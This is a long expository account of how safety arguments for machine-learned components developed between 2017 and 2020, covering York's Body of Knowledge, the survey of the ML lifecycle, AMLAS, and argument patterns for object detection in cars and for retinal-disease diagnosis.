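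The University of York's *3.2.1 Managing failures of machine learned elements* then requires effective mitigations, which may include new requirements for the implementation or changes to the system's design. The hospital could, for instance, retrain the trolley's model with more pictures of wheelchairs, or add a bumper that cuts the power on contact. The bumper would reduce the danger without improving the model, so the safety of a learnt component depends partly on the rest of the system.

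Both entries still give their practical guidance as "To be determined". They list the failure of a learnt component as something to consider, but give no method for finding the failures or judging the mitigations.

### The learnt model in the safety case

The early BoK documents also had a template safety case, which raised the question of where a learnt component belongs in an argument. In slides setting out the programme's view at the start of 2020, McDermid proposed keeping the core of the assurance case the same as for a system without machine learning and adding a confidence argument to deal with the uncertainties of the learnt model.

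A fragment of an argument for a road vehicle in the slides shows what this core might contain. Its main claim is that the specification is "sufficiently free from insufficiencies", and the context is the ODD and a definition of hazardous conditions. Two sub-claims support it:

- Engineers understand the ODD well enough. The evidence is an analysis of the ODD.
- They have identified the scenarios in which the specified behaviour could be hazardous. The evidence is a safety analysis at the level of the whole vehicle and a list of the scenarios.

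This fragment applies equally to software written by a person and software learnt by a computer. It addresses a gap in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which considers only the effects of failures. A lane-keeping function can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, if the designers didn't think of roadworks. Carmakers were beginning to deal with such cases under a separate specification, ISO PAS 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

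Under McDermid's plan, carmakers could add to the processes and documents they already had for the core argument instead of starting again. The programme was still experimenting with the approach in the context of ISO 26262, and the slides include no results.

The plan fits less well with York's own 2011 rule that claims on the causal chain to a hazard belong in the safety argument. If the trolley hits a wheelchair user because its training data contain no wheelchairs, the data are part of that chain, and an argument about them belongs at least partly with the main safety claims. AMLAS went further in this direction. Hawkins and colleagues divide the main claim about the component into an argument about its development, which includes the data and the learning, and another about its deployment.

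### What entry 2.3 left to be done

Entry 2.3 starts from safety requirements that others have already allocated to the learnt part. That work belongs to earlier entries in the BoK, where engineers identify hazards, set safety requirements for the system, and work out what each of the four functions must do. They then need requirements for individual components. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.2.2.2 Defining requirements on understanding components* is the entry for a person detector, but its guidance is also still "To be determined".

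The missing step is hard. Suppose the trolley's understanding function has to recognise a person in time for the trolley to stop. The trolley moves at 1.5 metres a second, and its camera takes ten pictures a second. If the detector misses a person in one picture, the trolley travels another 15 centimetres before the next, which is probably harmless. If it misses the same person in 20 pictures in a row, the trolley travels three metres.

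Two detectors might both recognise people in 95% of test pictures but make different mistakes. The first makes its mistakes at random, so it almost always detects a person within a few tenths of a second. The second misses every wheelchair user, and they appear in 5% of the pictures, so a car relying on it will keep driving towards a person in a wheelchair.

The sub-entries of 2.3 would help here, because a developer who covered every scenario in the training and test data would probably notice the wheelchair problem. But the developer would still have to decide how many misses in a row are acceptable, at what distance, and for which groups of people. The three sub-objectives all refer to "the safety requirements", but they include no step for translating these into terms that apply to a model, or for validating the translation. The BoK has a separate entry on validating safety requirements,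 but it is in the area on the system's behaviour.

McDermid's slides suggest that he was aware of a similar weakness. In them he discussed three objectives of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle regulations. The objectives are that automated driving should never be careless or dangerous, should always be able to avoid collisions, and should perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. McDermid associated the third objective with validating the requirements, and thought the programme's work provided a basis "especially" for the first two. He also wrote that there was no commonly agreed way to argue that learnt functions are safe.

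The BoK's vocabulary was also imprecise. It defines a component as an "element that forms part of a system", which could be anything from a camera lens to all of a car's perception software. Its machine learning entries refer variously to an implementation, a learned algorithm, a learned model and elements implemented using machine learning. Such loose wording is tolerable in a list of objectives, but the reader of a safety case has to know exactly what each claim is about. AMLAS distinguishes the model, such as a neural network, from the component, which is the model together with the hardware and software it runs on.

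By the end of 2019, York had objectives for the data, the learning and the verification of a learnt component, but Entry 2.3 had no full procedure for getting from the system's safety requirements to a finished argument.

### Filling the Body of Knowledge

The first practical guidance went online on 8 April 2020, a year after Hawkins's document. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme announced it in *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020), which describes the BoK as the "central pillar" of all the programme's work, with 67 areas for consideration. The York team, the programme's visiting fellows and the demonstrator projects had written the guidance, and readers could offer their own by email.

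The undated index on York's site links to guidance under 28 headings, so well over half of the areas seem to have remained empty. The coverage is uneven, as one would expect from a collection that relied on volunteers and on projects with their own interests. The entry on interactions between people and machines has contributions from social care, manufacturing, healthcare, aviation and two automotive projects, while the area on gaining approval has guidance under only two headings.

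Machine learning did comparatively well. Entry 2.3 and all three of its sub-entries have guidance, and verification has three sets, one from the York team and two from other projects. The gaps are on either side of these entries:

| Step for a learnt component | Entry | Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set requirements for a component that does the understanding | 2.2.2.2 | To be determined |
| Choose the technology and meet the requirements | 2.3 | Available |
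| Collect sufficient training data | 2.3.1 | Available |
| Learn the model in a suitable way | 2.3.2 | Available |
| Verify the model | 2.3.3 | Available |
| Find ways in which it could fail in operation | 3.1.6 | To be determined |
| Mitigate those failures | 3.2.1 | To be determined |

AMLAS covers much of what was missing. Its first two stages deal with the requirements for the component and the model, and its last stage includes identifying erroneous behaviour, monitoring for it and responding safely. The match suggests that the authors were filling gaps they knew about, particularly since Hawkins had written the 2019 structure. But they did not give this as a reason in print, and anyone who wanted a complete safety case for a learnt component would have needed the same steps.

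The citations are firmer evidence. AMLAS lists the BoK five times among its references, once as a whole and once each for entry 2.3 and its three sub-entries, all dated December 2020. It directs readers to entry 2.3 in its first stage for additional guidance on using machine learning, and to the BoK as a whole in its last stage for help arguing that a component remains safe during operation. The second reference is less helpful than it looks, because the entries on the failures of learnt components presumably had no guidance in 2020 if they have none now.

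York has since given the BoK a less prominent place. The guidance page of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the programme's successor, lists the BoK after two methods: SACE, for the safety of whole autonomous systems in complex environments, and AMLAS. York now keeps at least some of the entries among its pages about the finished programme. The page for entry 2.2.2.2 has the new centre's contact details but still no guidance.

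## The survey of the machine-learning lifecycle, 2019

In May 2019, a month after Hawkins set out the structure of the Body of Knowledge, Rob Ashmore and colleagues released their survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. Ashmore worked on it as a visiting fellow of the AAIP, which partly funded the research. The survey reviews more than two decades of work on machine learning for methods that could produce evidence that a learnt component is safe enough for its intended use. When York announced the paper on 1 July, it was under review at a journal, and Ashmore and colleagues were inviting comments. *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted a revised version in 2021.

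Earlier surveys had covered parts of the subject, such as safe reinforcement learning or the verification of neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki's method for automotive software came closest to covering the whole process, but it usually named only one technique for each activity. Ashmore and his co-authors wanted to cover every stage in a single survey, because they thought nobody could assure a learnt component without understanding the process that produced it.

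### Four stages and the ways back

The survey divides the machine learning lifecycle into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. One of its examples is a model that classifies British road signs for a self-driving car.

**Data management** starts from the model's requirements and produces two data sets, one for training and one for verification. Engineers collect pictures of signs, on the road or in a simulator, and preprocess them, for example by making them the same size and labelling them. Where real pictures are scarce, expensive or dangerous to get, engineers augment the collection, usually by deriving new samples from existing ones. They also analyse the data to find what is missing. An independent team can use the verification set, which may include cases chosen to test a particular point.

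**Model learning** includes choosing a type of model and training it to reduce the loss. Engineers also choose the hyperparameters, which are the settings of the training algorithm, and may use transfer learning, which means starting from a model trained for a related task. They hold back some of the training data to check progress. Machine learning engineers call this check "validation", but the word has a different meaning in the Body of Knowledge.

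In model verification, engineers encode the requirements as tests and mathematical properties, run the tests on the verification set, and, where possible, prove that the model has the properties. A failed proof typically yields a counterexample, an input for which the property does not hold.

Model deployment consists of integrating the model into the system, monitoring it and updating it. Engineers can monitor the model's inputs, its surroundings, its internal state and its outputs.

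Engineers can return to an earlier stage at several points in the process. If a trained model performs badly, they go back to data management with a "performance deficit report". If it fails verification, they return to the data or to the learning, depending on the fault. A classifier that misses snow-covered signs may need more pictures of snow, or a different type of model if it already had plenty of them. Data from the system in operation can also be used to train later versions. In the revised version of the paper, Ashmore and colleagues describe the process as a spiral and add that the stages and activities reflect experience from more than 15 of the programme's projects.

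Hawkins and colleagues gave the last four stages of AMLAS exactly these four names, in the same order. Two of the survey's three authors also co-wrote AMLAS, so the matching names are stronger evidence of the stages' origin than the looser match with entry 2.3 of the Body of Knowledge.

### Fourteen desiderata

For each stage, the authors list "desiderata", the properties that its output should have:

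| Stage | Desideratum | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data management | Relevant | The data suit the intended use. German road signs would not do for a car in Britain. |
| | Complete | The data cover the possible inputs in suitable combinations. A set where each kind of animal always has the same background fails. |
| | Balanced | The data contain enough samples of each class and feature. |
| | Accurate | The measurements and labels are correct. |
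| Model learning | Performant | The model does well on measures that suit the system and its environment. |
| | Robust | The model copes with inputs unlike its training data, for example from a flooded road or after a sensor failure. |
| | Reusable | Engineers can use the model, or parts of it, in another system. |
| | Interpretable | People can analyse the model's output and the decisions based on it. |
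| Model verification | Comprehensive | The results cover all the requirements, the operating conditions and the earlier desiderata. |
| | Contextually relevant | The tests correspond to real conditions, such as weather instead of image contrast. |
| | Comprehensible | The people who use the results can understand them and trace the cause of a failure. |
| Model deployment | Fit-for-purpose | The model suits this particular system. |
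| | Tolerated | The rest of the system can cope with an occasional wrong output. |
| | Adaptable | Engineers can easily change the model after deployment. |

The balance of a data set depends only on the data, and engineers can check the balance between classes by counting, whereas completeness depends on how the data compare with the world. A data set with a thousand pictures of every sign would be balanced, but it would be incomplete if all the pictures were taken in sunshine.

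"Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle" derives its list from the literature and does not test whether a component with all fourteen properties would be safe. Some of the properties, such as reusability, have little to do with safety. Reusing a model mainly saves money, and it can carry the model's faults into the new system. Picardi and colleagues later treated the other three properties listed for models as the most relevant to safety.

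The 2021 revision is less strict than the 2019 version. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues wrote that models should have all four properties, and that a model's output "must be explainable" for use in a safety-critical system. In the revision, they asked for "some or all" of the four and wrote that explainable output "may be necessary". They also added trade-offs between desiderata as an open challenge. For example, a highly reusable model will probably be easy to adapt but may be harder to test in a way relevant to any one context, and an explainable model may give attackers something to exploit.

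### Completeness, worked through

Completeness has the most precise definition of the fourteen. Ashmore and colleagues define it with four sets of inputs:

- **The input domain, *I*,** contains everything the model can accept. For greyscale pictures of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 possible values for each pixel, *I* has 256^65,536 members, a number with almost 158,000 digits.
- **The operational domain, *O* ⊂ *I*,** contains the inputs that the model may receive in its intended use.
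- **The failure domain, *F* ⊂ *I*,** contains the inputs it may receive when another part of the system has failed.
- **The adversarial domain, *A* ⊂ *I*,** contains the inputs it may receive during an attack. Some of these are pictures with small changes that make the model give the wrong answer.

A picture taken with a fly on the lens belongs to *O* because the fly is part of the environment, while one taken through a cracked lens belongs to *F*.

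To look for gaps in *I*, engineers can plot how the samples are distributed over each feature, compare densely and sparsely sampled regions, and search for large "empty hyper-rectangles", which are ranges of several features with no samples in them. Suppose the sign classifier's developers have many pictures of nearby signs at night and many of distant signs by day, but none of distant signs at night. Separate plots of distance and light level would look fine, because the gap appears only when the two features are considered together. If the car then meets a distant sign at night, the system should be able to detect that the model lacks relevant training data.

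This works because someone thought to record distance and light. A search over raw pixels would be almost useless, since nearly all of *I* is empty and most of it is noise that no camera on a road would produce. The engineers therefore have to know which part of *I* makes up *O*. "Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle" suggests finding out by breaking down the requirements and by using "situation coverage", a criterion that York researchers proposed in 2015 for testing autonomous robots. But it also states, in discussing verification, that the machine learning workflow has no formal, traceable breakdown of requirements, so the first suggestion relies on work that the lifecycle doesn't include.

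Once engineers have found a gap in *O*, they can try to fill it with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate the distribution of each class and produces new samples. However, a network trained without images of distant signs at night may not produce realistic ones. The survey lists as a separate open challenge how to show that synthetic data represent the real world.

For *F*, engineers can use the system's architecture to work out which failures would reach the model. Some would not, for example if the system stops using a camera that has failed its built-in test. Breaking cameras on a moving car to collect the resulting images is expensive and unsafe, so engineers will usually have to simulate the remaining failures. For *A*, they can try the known attacks and some malformed inputs, but this doesn't protect the model against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

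The survey reports one open challenge for each of the three smaller domains. It found no adequate way to measure how completely a data set covers *O* or *A*, and no verifiable way to generate samples from *F*. The revised version adds lists of factors drawn from the operational design domain to help with *O*, but all three challenges remain.

### What the methods covered

The survey rates methods in four tables, one for each stage. The tables show which activities typically use a method and which may use it, and whether the method supports a desideratum fully or partly. They contain 62 entries in total, and the authors list 35 open challenges:

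| Stage | Methods | Where methods were scarce | Open challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data management | 18 | Preprocessing, and the accuracy of data | 11 |
| Model learning | 13 | Reusable and interpretable models | 10 |
| Model verification | 19 | Formal verification, and results that are relevant and comprehensible | 8 |
| Model deployment | 12 | Updating, with only two methods | 6 |

These ratings show where methods exist but give little information about how well they work. A full mark for "robust" means that a method helps with robustness, but it doesn't show how much the method helps or whether that is enough for a car. The survey doesn't rank the open challenges either, and its revised version explains that the ranking would depend on where engineers use the model.

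The survey offers possible explanations for the gaps. Accuracy may have received little attention because researchers often use ready-made data sets such as ImageNet and seldom have to collect or label data. Little work existed on updating autonomous systems, perhaps because few manufacturers, if any, had many in service. Ten of the eleven challenges in data management fall outside the core process of learning a model, and the survey describes them as neglected in the research literature.

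Labelling is one of these neglected subjects. A person walking astride a bicycle could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and two people labelling the same picture may disagree. Another is data leakage, where the training data contain information the model won't have when it is used. For example, hospital patients who already have a diagnosis may have distinctive identification numbers, so a diagnostic model could learn to rely on the number instead of the scan.

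Verification results are often hard to relate to the real world. Formal methods can prove that a neural network's decision is stable near a given input. If *h* is the model and *x* is a picture of a stop sign, the proof shows that *h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every picture *x*′ within some distance ε of *x*. This guarantee is strong, but ε measures distance between pictures, and it is hard to tell which fogs or shadows fall within it, because fog that a driver would hardly notice can change every pixel.

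DeepTest adds realistic fog or lens distortion to a picture and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. This is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, although it proves nothing about cases the tool didn't generate. The survey found that tools like this worked for driving, but that nobody had a general way to build them for other uses.

It was also unclear how much testing is enough. For conventional software, testers can measure what fraction of the code's branches they have exercised. A neural network runs much the same code whatever it has learnt, so this measure is almost no guide to its behaviour. Researchers had proposed measures based on the data or on the network's internal structure, but had not shown how useful a given level of coverage was in practice. The survey concluded that no one could set a threshold.

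For deployment, the survey assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong. The system has to detect a wrong output and replace it, for example with the last good output or a conventional program's result. A simple monitor can reject unreasonable outputs, but if it is too strict, it removes the benefit of using machine learning. Engineers can also run several models and combine their answers. This protects the system only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same data may well share the same gaps. How much independence engineers can achieve remained an open challenge.

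### From survey to practical guidance

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson also wrote the cross-domain guidance on machine learning for the Body of Knowledge. Their entry, *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, reproduces the lifecycle, often word for word. Its main page describes the activities, desiderata and methods for deployment, and its three sub-entries cover data, learning and verification.

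The University of York guidance on training data ends with a short procedure:

1. Take the requirements that the model has to satisfy.
2. Produce training data that meet these requirements and have the desired properties, with appropriate methods for collection, preprocessing, augmentation and analysis.
3. Do the same again, independently, to produce the verification data.

This puts the survey's material in an order that a developer can follow. It doesn't specify which methods are appropriate or when the data are good enough, and given the open challenges, it could hardly have done so in general.

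In the survey, a good model reproduces the relationship in its training data and meets "non-functional" requirements such as speed. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme guidance on learning adds that the model must satisfy the defined safety requirements. On the main page, Ashmore and colleagues add that the model's requirements, derived from the system's requirements, define what the model must be fit for.

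The main page omits the survey's six open challenges for deployment and refers readers to the survey for details of the methods. A developer who reads only that page will find a table of methods for monitoring and updating a model, but won't learn, for example, that nobody had a reliable way to detect quickly when inputs no longer resembled the training data.

### No route from hazards, and no argument

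In the survey, requirements are an input to the lifecycle. Ashmore and colleagues write that engineers derive the model's requirements from those for the whole system, but the survey, like entry 2.3, gives no procedure for doing this.

Only one activity deals with the content of requirements, encoding them as tests and properties, and it belongs to the third stage. By then the engineers have already collected the data and chosen the loss function, both of which depend on what the model is supposed to do. The survey warns that misunderstood requirements can lead to unrepresentative data and to loss functions that miss the original intent, which is York's second principle of software safety applied to learning. It recommends that someone consider the requirements independently.

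Without a link to hazards, the desiderata don't distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. A data set with equal numbers of stop signs and parking signs is balanced, although missing a stop sign is far worse. Some of the methods in the survey can account for this. For example, engineers can use cost curves to weight some errors more heavily than others when they compare models. But the weights have to come from an analysis of the hazards, which the survey doesn't include. The survey also excludes the assurance of the overall system, on the grounds that it is far too large a subject for the paper.

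The survey contains no safety argument either. According to the introduction, the evidence must be thorough enough for compelling assurance cases. The tables connect each method to the desiderata it supports, but nothing connects the desiderata to a claim that the system is safe. An engineer with proof that the training data are balanced would still have to decide which claim it supports, and whether it belongs in the main safety argument or in a confidence argument.

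In the revised version, Ashmore and colleagues make this limit explicit. They use "assurance" to mean evidence that supports safety arguments, and add that the structure of the argument also has to be credible. By then, Picardi and colleagues, including Calinescu and Paterson, had used the desiderata in confidence arguments and put a requirements stage before data management.

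## The first argument patterns: eye disease and automated driving, 2017 to 2019

When Ashmore and his co-authors released their survey in 2019, two groups were already working on the safety argument it left out. Engineers at the car supplier Bosch were studying how cars detect objects, and researchers at York were studying a system that diagnoses eye disease.

### A safety argument for a car's object detector

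In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) outlined a safety argument for a neural network that detects objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid hitting them. The network may miss a pedestrian even though nothing in the car has failed. They call this kind of weakness, which ISO 26262 doesn't cover, a "functional insufficiency". Their main claim is that the remaining risk from such insufficiencies is acceptable.

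They support it with one sub-claim for each cause of insufficiency:

- The training data reflect the environment where the car will drive, including situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage.
- The network still works when the environment changes, for example because other drivers behave differently around self-driving cars.
- The network behaves consistently in critical situations. Pictures altered to fool a network show that it can learn to rely on the wrong features.
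- The network works in the car as it did during training, even if the car processes its images differently.
- The network still works after changes to the car, such as a new lens or a camera mounted at a different height.

Each sub-claim needs several kinds of evidence. Some of it could come from checks while the car is driving, such as whether an object in one frame also appears in the following frames until it leaves the camera's view.

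An argument over causes is incomplete if its list of causes is incomplete. The authors took their causes partly from other researchers' work, and they wrote that the example should not be seen as a comprehensive safety case. They also expected that engineers would have to develop entirely new verification techniques to get the evidence.

The paper's most lasting idea was its use of "contracts". A contract lists assumptions about a component's surroundings and the behaviour the component guarantees if they hold. The network's contract might specify the distance from which it must locate people, its minimum accuracy and its maximum miss rate. Those numbers only make sense with assumptions about the rest of the car, such as that it can brake in time for a person detected 10 metres ahead. The authors concluded that nobody can judge the safety of a learnt function without understanding the system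 around it in detail. The paper does not include the derivation of the requirements.

York contributed little to this work beyond the notation. The paper's reference list has only one item by York researchers, a 2004 description of GSN by Tim Kelly and Rob Weaver.

### How much a test result proves

Two years later the groups were working together. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) had three authors from Bosch and two from York, Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins. Simon Burton listed both Bosch and the AAIP as affiliations. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020) calls him a fellow of the programme and announces a report on automated driving that he wrote with Hawkins.

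The 2019 paper replaces the argument over causes with a main claim that the model has its required safety properties, to a required level of performance, in a defined operating environment. This structure and five of its six assurance claim points, which mark where authors must give a reason, came from York's medical work of the same year. At the sixth, authors must explain why the test results support the claim about performance. Burton explained on York's website that standards and best practice for automated driving were still in development, so developers needed such arguments to show how their evidence supported their claims.

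The paper sets out the problem in a few formulas. Let *M*(*i*) be the model's output for an input *i*, and *T*(*i*) the correct output. Ideally *M*(*i*) = *T*(*i*) for every input, but nobody can write down *T* for every picture of a street. The contract asks for less. If an input satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output must satisfy the guarantees *G*:

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

No detector manages this every time, so the claim in the safety case is about a probability. In simplified notation, with *p* as the required performance, it is:

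P(*G* | *A*) > *p*

Engineers can't measure this probability directly. They take a sample *S* of inputs and measure something about it, *E*(*S*), such as the proportion of tests that the model passes. They then set a target *t* and rely on a further step:

*E*(*S*) > *t* ⇒ P(*G* | *A*) > *p*

Most test reports infer performance on the road from test results without defending the inference. If a detector passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases, but only if the test pictures resemble those the car will encounter. If all of them show dry roads, the result doesn't measure how often the detector fails in rain. Burton and colleagues presented the formulas as a starting point for discussion, not as a complete mathematical model.

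They derived four claims that developers should defend, and used them to assess ordinary testing and a method that searches for small changes to a picture that would alter the network's answer:

| Claim to defend | Testing on a set of pictures | Searching for harmful small changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The method finds the relevant faults | It measures overall performance but can miss a systematic fault | It finds only the kinds of fault that analysts define beforehand |
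| The measurement is relevant | Failures on realistic pictures point directly to weaknesses, though the road may differ from the test set | The connection with performance on the road is unclear |
| The sample is representative | The test set probably shares the biases of the training data | The search is exhaustive near each chosen picture, so the result depends on the choice |
| The result extends to other inputs | The size and make-up of the test set restrict what developers can conclude | The authors found no clear method |

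They concluded that existing ways of evaluating performance provide evidence of "only limited value" for a safety case, and suggested combining several techniques with different weaknesses.

Their experiment concerned pedestrians who are partly hidden, for example behind a pushchair. They trained a small image-recognition network on CityPersons, a collection of street pictures with labelled pedestrians. They then searched the network's feature maps, which are intermediate results that respond to particular patterns, for ones that responded to people's legs. Next, they masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 pictures from Munich. The ten feature maps they reported were active in 80–85% of cases without the mask and in only 5–25% with it.

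This shows that parts of the network depend on seeing legs, which a pass rate alone would not have revealed. But the researchers had chosen those feature maps because they responded to legs, so a drop was unsurprising. The paper doesn't report how many masked pedestrians the network failed to detect, so its measurements don't fully support its remark about an "undue focus on lower body". The experiment is better evidence that test sets can hide such a dependence than that this particular network is dangerous.

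### The retinal study

York's medical work began with a system developed by the AI company DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and University College London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. It reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light, and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

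The system has two neural networks:

1. **The segmentation network** turns a scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a pool of fluid or a fault in the image. The researchers trained it on 877 scans. Specialists had drawn the correct map on about three of the 128 slices in each scan, which was as much work as mapping about 21 scans completely.
2. **The classification network** reads the map and recommends a referral. It also estimates the probabilities of ten diagnoses. Its training set consisted of tissue maps from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, with the diagnosis and the appropriate referral for each.

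The segmentation network automatically produced the maps for the 14,884 scans, so any systematic mistake it made also entered the classification network's training data.

Some parts of a scan are too unclear for anyone to identify the tissue, so the researchers trained five copies of each network. The five segmentation networks each produce a map, each of the five classification networks processes all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results. The maps differ only where the scan is ambiguous, and there a clinician can see several plausible interpretations.

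De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 patients who were not in the training set. They determined the correct referral from each patient's later records, which included information not available at the first visit. The system made 55 wrong recommendations, an error rate of 5.5%. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans, and the best two specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. The system did significantly better than the other six experts, but its difference from the best two was not statistically significant. When the experts could also use a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes, five of them performed about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

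### The argument behind the results

De Fauw and colleagues reported their study in a scientific paper without a GSN diagram. Picardi and Habli (2019) drew one in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, using only the study's reasoning and data. They call the result an assurance case because it concerns performance and doesn't directly address patient safety.

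The main claim for the classification network is that it matches or exceeds expert performance when it receives tissue maps. Two sub-claims cover the comparisons with experts who saw only the scans and with experts who also had the notes. The evidence is the results on referral decisions. The context includes the training, validation and test data, the experts' years of experience, and the source of the correct answers.

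The diagram supports the claim about performance directly with a set of test results. It contains no argument that the training data were good enough, that the network was a sensible choice or that the comparison was the right one. Readers have to take all of that on trust, as readers of the original paper did.

The argument for the segmentation network has more parts. One claim is that its maps agree with the specialists' maps where the scan is clear. Another, supported by a video of the five copies' different interpretations, is that the copies deal with ambiguous areas. A third is that clinicians can readily view the maps, which should help them understand a recommendation. Picardi and Habli marked this third claim as still to be developed because it was unclear how well the display worked or whether clinical experts would accept it.

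They also misattribute two scores, an error that supports their own case for scrutinising evidence. They present 99.21% and 99.93% as evidence of the segmentation network's performance on two types of scanner, but De Fauw and colleagues report these figures for urgent referrals by the whole system. Each is the area under a curve that shows how well the system separates urgent patients from the rest, where 100% means perfect separation. A good score for the whole system suggests that the maps were good enough for this purpose, but it doesn't measure the maps themselves.

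The diagrams omit the part of the study most relevant to safety. De Fauw and colleagues gave wrong referrals penalty points based roughly on how many weeks they might delay an urgent patient's treatment. Referring such a patient for observation only carried the maximum penalty of 100 points. The system had a lower average penalty than any of the experts. A safety case would need something like this, because an unnecessary appointment and avoidable blindness count equally in an error rate.

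Picardi and Habli noticed that their arguments for both networks had the same form and drew a preliminary pattern. It has one performance claim, one item of evidence and six items of context: the technology, the setting, the benchmark, and the training, validation and test data. They wanted developers and assessors to examine the links between these items instead of only asking whether the score was high enough.

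They left larger questions open, such as whether matching human experts is an acceptable standard of safety and how to account for human and organisational factors. They also doubted that regulators were ready to assess machine learning. Kelly had warned in 2008 that the developers of a new technology often know much more about it than its independent assessors do.

### Six questions for an assessor

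In September 2019, Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli presented a fuller pattern at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. They had drawn it from the retinal study and two other medical studies, one on detecting irregular heartbeats and one on choosing treatments for sepsis in intensive care. They identified six weaknesses in the implicit argument and worked out the pattern in detail on the retinal system. The published data on that system show why an assessor would ask about each weakness.

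All the scans came from Moorfields, a leading specialist hospital with 32 sites in and around London. A quarter of the test patients needed an urgent referral. A high-street optician sees far fewer such patients, so the same system's urgent referrals would more often be wrong there. Suppose a system finds every urgent case but raises a false alarm for 2% of the other patients. If 25 patients in 100 are urgent, it produces 25 correct alarms and one or two false ones. If one patient in 100 is urgent, it produces one correct alarm and about two false ones, so most of its urgent referrals are wrong.

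The claim that the system is as good as an expert depends on which experts it is compared with. The eight in the study all worked at Moorfields and had between 2.5 and 21 years of experience. They agreed with one another on only 63.5% of cases, even with all the information. Clinicians normally have the patient's notes, so the fairer comparison is the one in which the experts had them too. In that comparison, five of the eight matched the system.

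An assessor would next ask about **the choice of model**. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was the same, 5.5%, so accuracy doesn't justify using two. The researchers used two because clinicians can inspect the map that the first network passes to the second, and because the system is easier to adapt to another type of scanner. If safety depends on clinicians spotting mistakes in the map, developers need evidence that clinicians do spot them. Picardi and Habli had to leave that claim undeveloped.

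The study left out conditions with fewer than ten cases, so the training data contained no examples of the rarest diseases. Some image faults were also scarce. Only nine of the 877 scans for the segmentation network contained a mirror artefact, where part of the eye outside the frame appears as a reflection. For the classification network, patients who needed only observation contributed about 9% of the training scans but made up 25% of the test set. This does not prove that the data were inadequate. The good test results suggest that the imbalance did little harm at Moorfields, but the implicit argument gives no reason to believe that.

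The study's test data for referrals are fairly strong. The 997 patients were separate from the training set, the researchers had calculated that they needed 553, and senior as well as junior graders checked the correct answers against full patient records. The evidence for the tissue maps is weaker. The paper calls the same 224 scans a test set in one place and a validation set in another, and the researchers used them to choose the segmentation network's settings, so they are not an independent test. This doesn't affect the referral results, which came from different patients.

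De Fauw and colleagues describe their learning process in detail, including the loss functions, the number of training steps and the schedule for reducing the learning rate. They report that two common techniques against overfitting did not help the segmentation network in preliminary experiments. An outside assessor could check this description but couldn't easily repeat the training, because the software includes proprietary parts that the team couldn't release and the patients' data are not public. Of the six items, only the learning process has no place in the preliminary pattern.

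### Five claim points and a pattern for data

The SAFECOMP pattern keeps the short argument from performance claim to test results. It attaches an assurance claim point to the context that the original study had left undefended, so that developers have to write a confidence argument at each one. Burton and colleagues took over the five claim points for cars, and their general wording shows how six questions fit into five places:

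| Claim point | What developers have to argue | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The assumptions about the operating environment and the rest of the system are valid | The setting |
| 2 | The benchmark is sufficient for the safety of the whole system | The benchmark |
| 3 | The type of model, its settings and the training process lead to a model that meets its requirements | The choice of model and the learning process |
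| 4 | The training data are sufficient for such a model | The training and validation data |
| 5 | The test data are sufficient to support the performance claim | The test data |

Arguments about different data sets have much in common, so the York team wrote a confidence pattern for data that developers can instantiate more than once, with different facts each time. For training data, developers mainly have to show that the model had enough suitable examples to learn from. For test data, they also have to show that the examples are independent of the training.

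At claim point 5, the retinal system's developers could first cite the number of patients, their separation from the training set and the use of later records. They would then have to name the remaining gaps, such as the missing rare conditions, and explain why these are tolerable. One possible reason is that a clinician also looks at every scan. This depends on the clinic's practice rather than the model, so it might no longer hold if the hospital used the system to save clinicians' time.

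Claim points 1 and 2 depend almost entirely on such facts. The York team left the questions about setting and benchmark to a wider safety case for the clinical system, and Burton and colleagues did the same for cars. This is reasonable, because a specialist in neural networks can't decide how many late referrals a health service should accept. But the pattern's main claim then depends on an argument that the pattern doesn't supply, and a model can satisfy everything else and still be unsafe if the benchmark is wrong.

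### The limits of the 2019 pattern

The pattern made the missing reasons visible, which was an improvement on a table of scores. The York team had suggested that it might suit other critical uses of machine learning, and Burton and colleagues used the same basic structure for pedestrian detection. This is modest evidence that the pattern generalises, because Habli and Hawkins co-wrote both papers and neither version was backed by a full safety case.

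The York researchers worked out the pattern on a single published study, which limits what anyone can conclude about the pattern's usefulness. The retinal system was already complete and its results were good. The researchers could describe how its developers might have justified their choices, but they couldn't see whether writing the argument earlier would have changed those choices.

The pattern also set out the claims developers should make, but not the work needed to support them. For example, a team using it would know that it had to justify calling its training data sufficient, but not how to collect the data, when to check them or what to do if it found only nine examples of an image fault. In 2020, Picardi and colleagues published patterns and processes together.

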